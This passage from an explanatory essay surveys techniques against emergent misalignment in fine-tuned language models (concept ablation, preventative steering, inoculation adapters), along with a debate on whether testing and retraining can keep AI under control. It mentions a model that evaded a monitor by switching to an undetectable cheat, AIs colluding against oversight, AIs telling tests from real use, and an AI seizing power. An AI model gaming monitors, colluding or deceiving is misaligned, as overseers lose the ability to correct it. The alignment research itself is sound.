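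*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the method cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. But it needed a lot of preparation. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations down into many features, which people then had to interpret for each model.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a more automatic search. It runs the original model and a copy that fine-tuning has made misaligned on 44 prompts, then looks for the features whose activity changed most. Further steps try to separate features that cause the bad behaviour from those that merely accompany it. Even the smallest autoencoder in that work has more than 60,000 features, so the search reduces the reading that people have to do. However, the developer must first produce the failure to learn what to block.

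### Adding a trait so that the weights need not learn it

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering, which adds an unwanted trait during training instead of removing it. It uses a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as evil or flattery. Lambert explains that an automated process can find a persona vector using only a plain-language description of the trait.

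Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, set out the steps. The developer collects answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite, runs the model on both, and averages the activations for each set. The difference between the averages is the vector v. At one layer during fine-tuning, the program replaces the activations h with

h + εv

where ε sets the strength. After training, the developer leaves out the added term.

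The usual explanation is that the vector already supplies the trait, so fitting the examples requires less change to the weights. Grant and colleagues found this explanation incomplete. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers, each update would normally have pushed its activations further in the "evil" direction, but with steering, the updates pushed them the opposite way. As an illustration, if the examples require a trait level of 5 and the vector adds 7, the weights can fit the examples by moving to −2. Steering still gave some protection when the researchers removed this part of the gradient, so something else must also be involved.

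Another language model scored the fine-tuned model for evil out of 100. After training on the most malicious data, the average score was 92 without steering and 33 with it. On milder data, steering cut the score from 34 to about 1. Steering also made a model that had already become evil much less so. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection.

Steering can also block things the developer wants the model to learn. Grant and colleagues wrote all the malicious answers in capital letters and treated the capitals as a harmless habit worth learning. Without steering, the model's later answers were 99% capitals, compared with 51% at the steering strength used above. Stronger steering stopped nearly all of the evil and also blocked the capitals. In the two-weight model, if the program added the button's full contribution to every output, the outputs would already be right, so training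 from (0, 0) would move neither weight and the model would never learn to value happiness.

Other side effects appear in behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught them either to make things up or to flatter users, with and without steering against the trait. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded on the HarmBench test.

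| Trait in the data | Model | Trait remaining with strongest steering | Harmful requests that succeeded without steering | With strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making things up | Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Making things up | Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Making things up | Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 91% | 6% |
| Flattery | Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Flattery | Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 20% | 14% |
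| Flattery | Qwen2.5 14B | 76% | 48% | 48% |

Steering against made-up answers affected the models' refusals far more than their honesty. The refusals mostly improved, probably because fine-tuning on false answers had weakened them. Steering against flattery had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. For the largest model, the HarmBench score did not change, but on another test the model went along with 59% of unsafe requests, up from 42%. General knowledge scores stayed nearly the same throughout, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these effects. Each figure comes from a single run.

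### How the methods compare

Methods of this kind are easy to overrate, because a method can prevent emergent misalignment simply by stopping fine-tuning from affecting anything beyond the training task. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, avoided this problem by using data that taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, both of which would normally spread to new conversations. In one experiment, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French, wanting the model to speak French without becoming broadly misaligned.

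Riché and colleagues ran nine experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Among the existing methods, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs on average, and concept ablation did somewhat worse. The rankings varied a lot between experiments, and the margins of error were wide. The researchers also compared these methods with their own, the inoculation adapter. They train a small set of added weights to produce the unwanted trait, freeze that set, and attach it while a second set learns the task, then discard the first set.

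In one test, developers fine-tuned a model only on French text in which every word was scrambled by a letter-shifting code. An adapter already handled the code during this training, and the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the code. The developers had chosen which of the two skills the model kept, even though every example contained both.

So these methods pass the test of control in some cases where data and scores alone wouldn't favor one goal over another. They also need something beyond access to the weights.

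| Method | What the developer changes | What the developer needs | Largest model in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Which weights learn from an example | Labels for at least some of the data | 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning, 32 billion in supervised training |
| Concept ablation | Removes a concept from the activations during training | A known direction for the concept | 70 billion |
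| Preventative steering | Adds a trait to the activations during training | A known direction for the trait | 70 billion |
| Inoculation adapters | Attaches weights that already have the trait | Data showing the trait by itself | 70 billion |

Such knowledge can be easier to get than a distinguishing example. To stop a model from valuing button presses, a developer might find a direction for "the button was pressed" by comparing stories in which somebody presses it with stories in which nobody does. The developer would not have to stage a conflict between the button and a user's happiness, or reward the right response to it. But the developer has to suspect that the button is a problem, and the direction has to represent the button and little else. If the directions for the button and for happiness had a cosine of 0.6 (0 means no overlap and 1 means identical), removing the button's direction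 would also remove 36% of the squared length of the happiness direction. The experiments above targeted traits that researchers could name and recognise, and none has yet shown the same precision for a long-term goal.

### Testing and retraining

Developers can try more than once to get a model's goal right. They can look for a situation where the trained model departs from what they intended, correct the data or the reward, train again, and repeat with new situations. The two-weight model needed only one round, but larger networks may need many.

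Sometimes the best correction is to go back to an earlier version of the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends stopping fine-tuning early as a defence against emergent misalignment, because this requires no work on the model's internals. It also describes a warning sign that Fierro and Roger found by comparing the changes in a model's weights with a known direction for misalignment. This comparison can reveal misalignment during training without questioning the model, though the evidence so far comes from models with about 7 billion weights.

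AI systems may also make the cycle much faster. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported that automated researchers had mitigated all ten of their target failures, in a study that included a comparison with 28 human researchers. If that result holds for other failures, a shortage of skilled people need not limit how many problems developers can fix. It is weaker evidence about unnoticed problems, because someone had already identified the target failures. The mitigations also may not have eliminated those failures entirely.

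AI can also help search for hidden triggers. Riché and colleagues had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each of several fine-tuned models, kept the 50 prompts that drew the most harmful answers from each, and tested them all on every model. On these prompts, the models trained with inoculation adapters weren't significantly more harmful than the original model. The researchers called this weak evidence that no hidden triggers remained, which seems right because an auditor can miss triggers.

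Once developers have repaired a model by training on a test case, passing that case again is weak evidence of how the model will behave in others. Dubiński and colleagues found that some retrained models seemed safe until a question resembled the original bad data. The best evidence that a repair worked would come from a separate team's tests, which the developers hadn't seen or trained on.

### How far can repeated correction go?

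Belrose thinks the ability to experiment gives developers an enormous advantage. In the discussion under Byrnes's post, she added that they can interrupt an AI's reasoning whenever they want or force it to explain itself in human language. Byrnes had objected that the AI he expects would keep learning after its release, so its developers' experiments would be out of date as soon as it learned anything new. Belrose replied that developers could include this learning in their experiments by letting copies of the AI learn for a while in different environments and seeing what happens. She accepted that continual learning is less stable, but pointed out that this would harm an AI's abilities as well. She would worry only if someone showed that it harms alignment more, and in ways that developers wouldn't notice.

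Researchers could test this by letting many copies of a corrected model keep learning for months in different jobs. Belrose's confidence would be justified if brief trials predicted how the copies later behaved when their intended goal conflicted with an easier one. It would be less justified if the corrections faded at unpredictable times while the copies kept their skills.

Marks was responding to the original essay, not directly to Belrose, and he shared her optimism about language models that aren't much smarter than the smartest people. He worried most about far more intelligent systems, which developers align in a controlled laboratory and then release into a world where many of their interactions are hard to monitor. Testing and retraining depend on somebody recognising a bad result. If a model's work only looks good, another round of training may reward the deception.

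The arithmetic puzzle in the routing experiment is a small example of this. Penalties removed every trick that the monitor could detect, and the model switched to one that the monitor couldn't detect. A developer who used the same monitor for testing would have concluded that the model didn't cheat. Routing did much better with the same faulty monitor, which supports the optimists, but the monitor could at least detect a related trick.

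Pope and Belrose answer this worry in their essay by arguing that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, thought this would work if developers could make sure that each generation was really aligned. But he thought it might not work if they could only prevent disasters by monitoring, because AIs could cooperate until their tasks became too hard for people to oversee. Marks agreed, and guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Pope and Belrose. He asked them for an argument beyond a feeling that repeated design and testing ought to work.

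Experiments can provide evidence on this before such systems exist. Researchers could choose tasks whose right answers they know, hide the answers from weaker evaluators, and let those evaluators use AI assistants to help them train a stronger model. If the true quality of the model's work kept rising along with the evaluators' ratings as the gap in ability grew, Marks would have less reason to worry. If the ratings rose while the quality fell, more rounds of the same training wouldn't help.

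Soares's objection, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, would remain even with perfect evaluators. He thinks people could solve alignment with enough time and experiments. But at some point an AI will for the first time have a real chance to overpower humanity, and if it takes that chance, nobody will be able to retrain it. Developers would have to rely on a theory of how the AI will behave, and first theories often fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics, for example, had many successes but gave wrong answers at very high energies. Soares also expects that a capable AI could tell a staged opportunity from a real one.

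He also worries about methods such as concept ablation, which depend on understanding a network's internals. He expects people to use that understanding to build more capable AIs before they learn from it how to align one. If so, the methods would keep improving but always lag behind the AIs they are meant to align.

No experiment can reproduce the situation Soares has in mind, but developers can keep a record of first attempts. Before a model gains a new power, such as control of a company's computers, they could write down how they expect it to behave and compare that only with what it does before any correction. A long run of accurate predictions, across large jumps in ability, would be evidence that their theories carry over to new conditions. Repeated surprises would support Soares, even if the developers fixed each one afterwards. Researchers can also measure how well models distinguish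 tests from real use, and whether they behave worse when they believe a situation is real. Developers will get many first attempts with limited stakes if abilities grow gradually, but little practice before a mistake becomes irreversible if abilities grow in a few large jumps.
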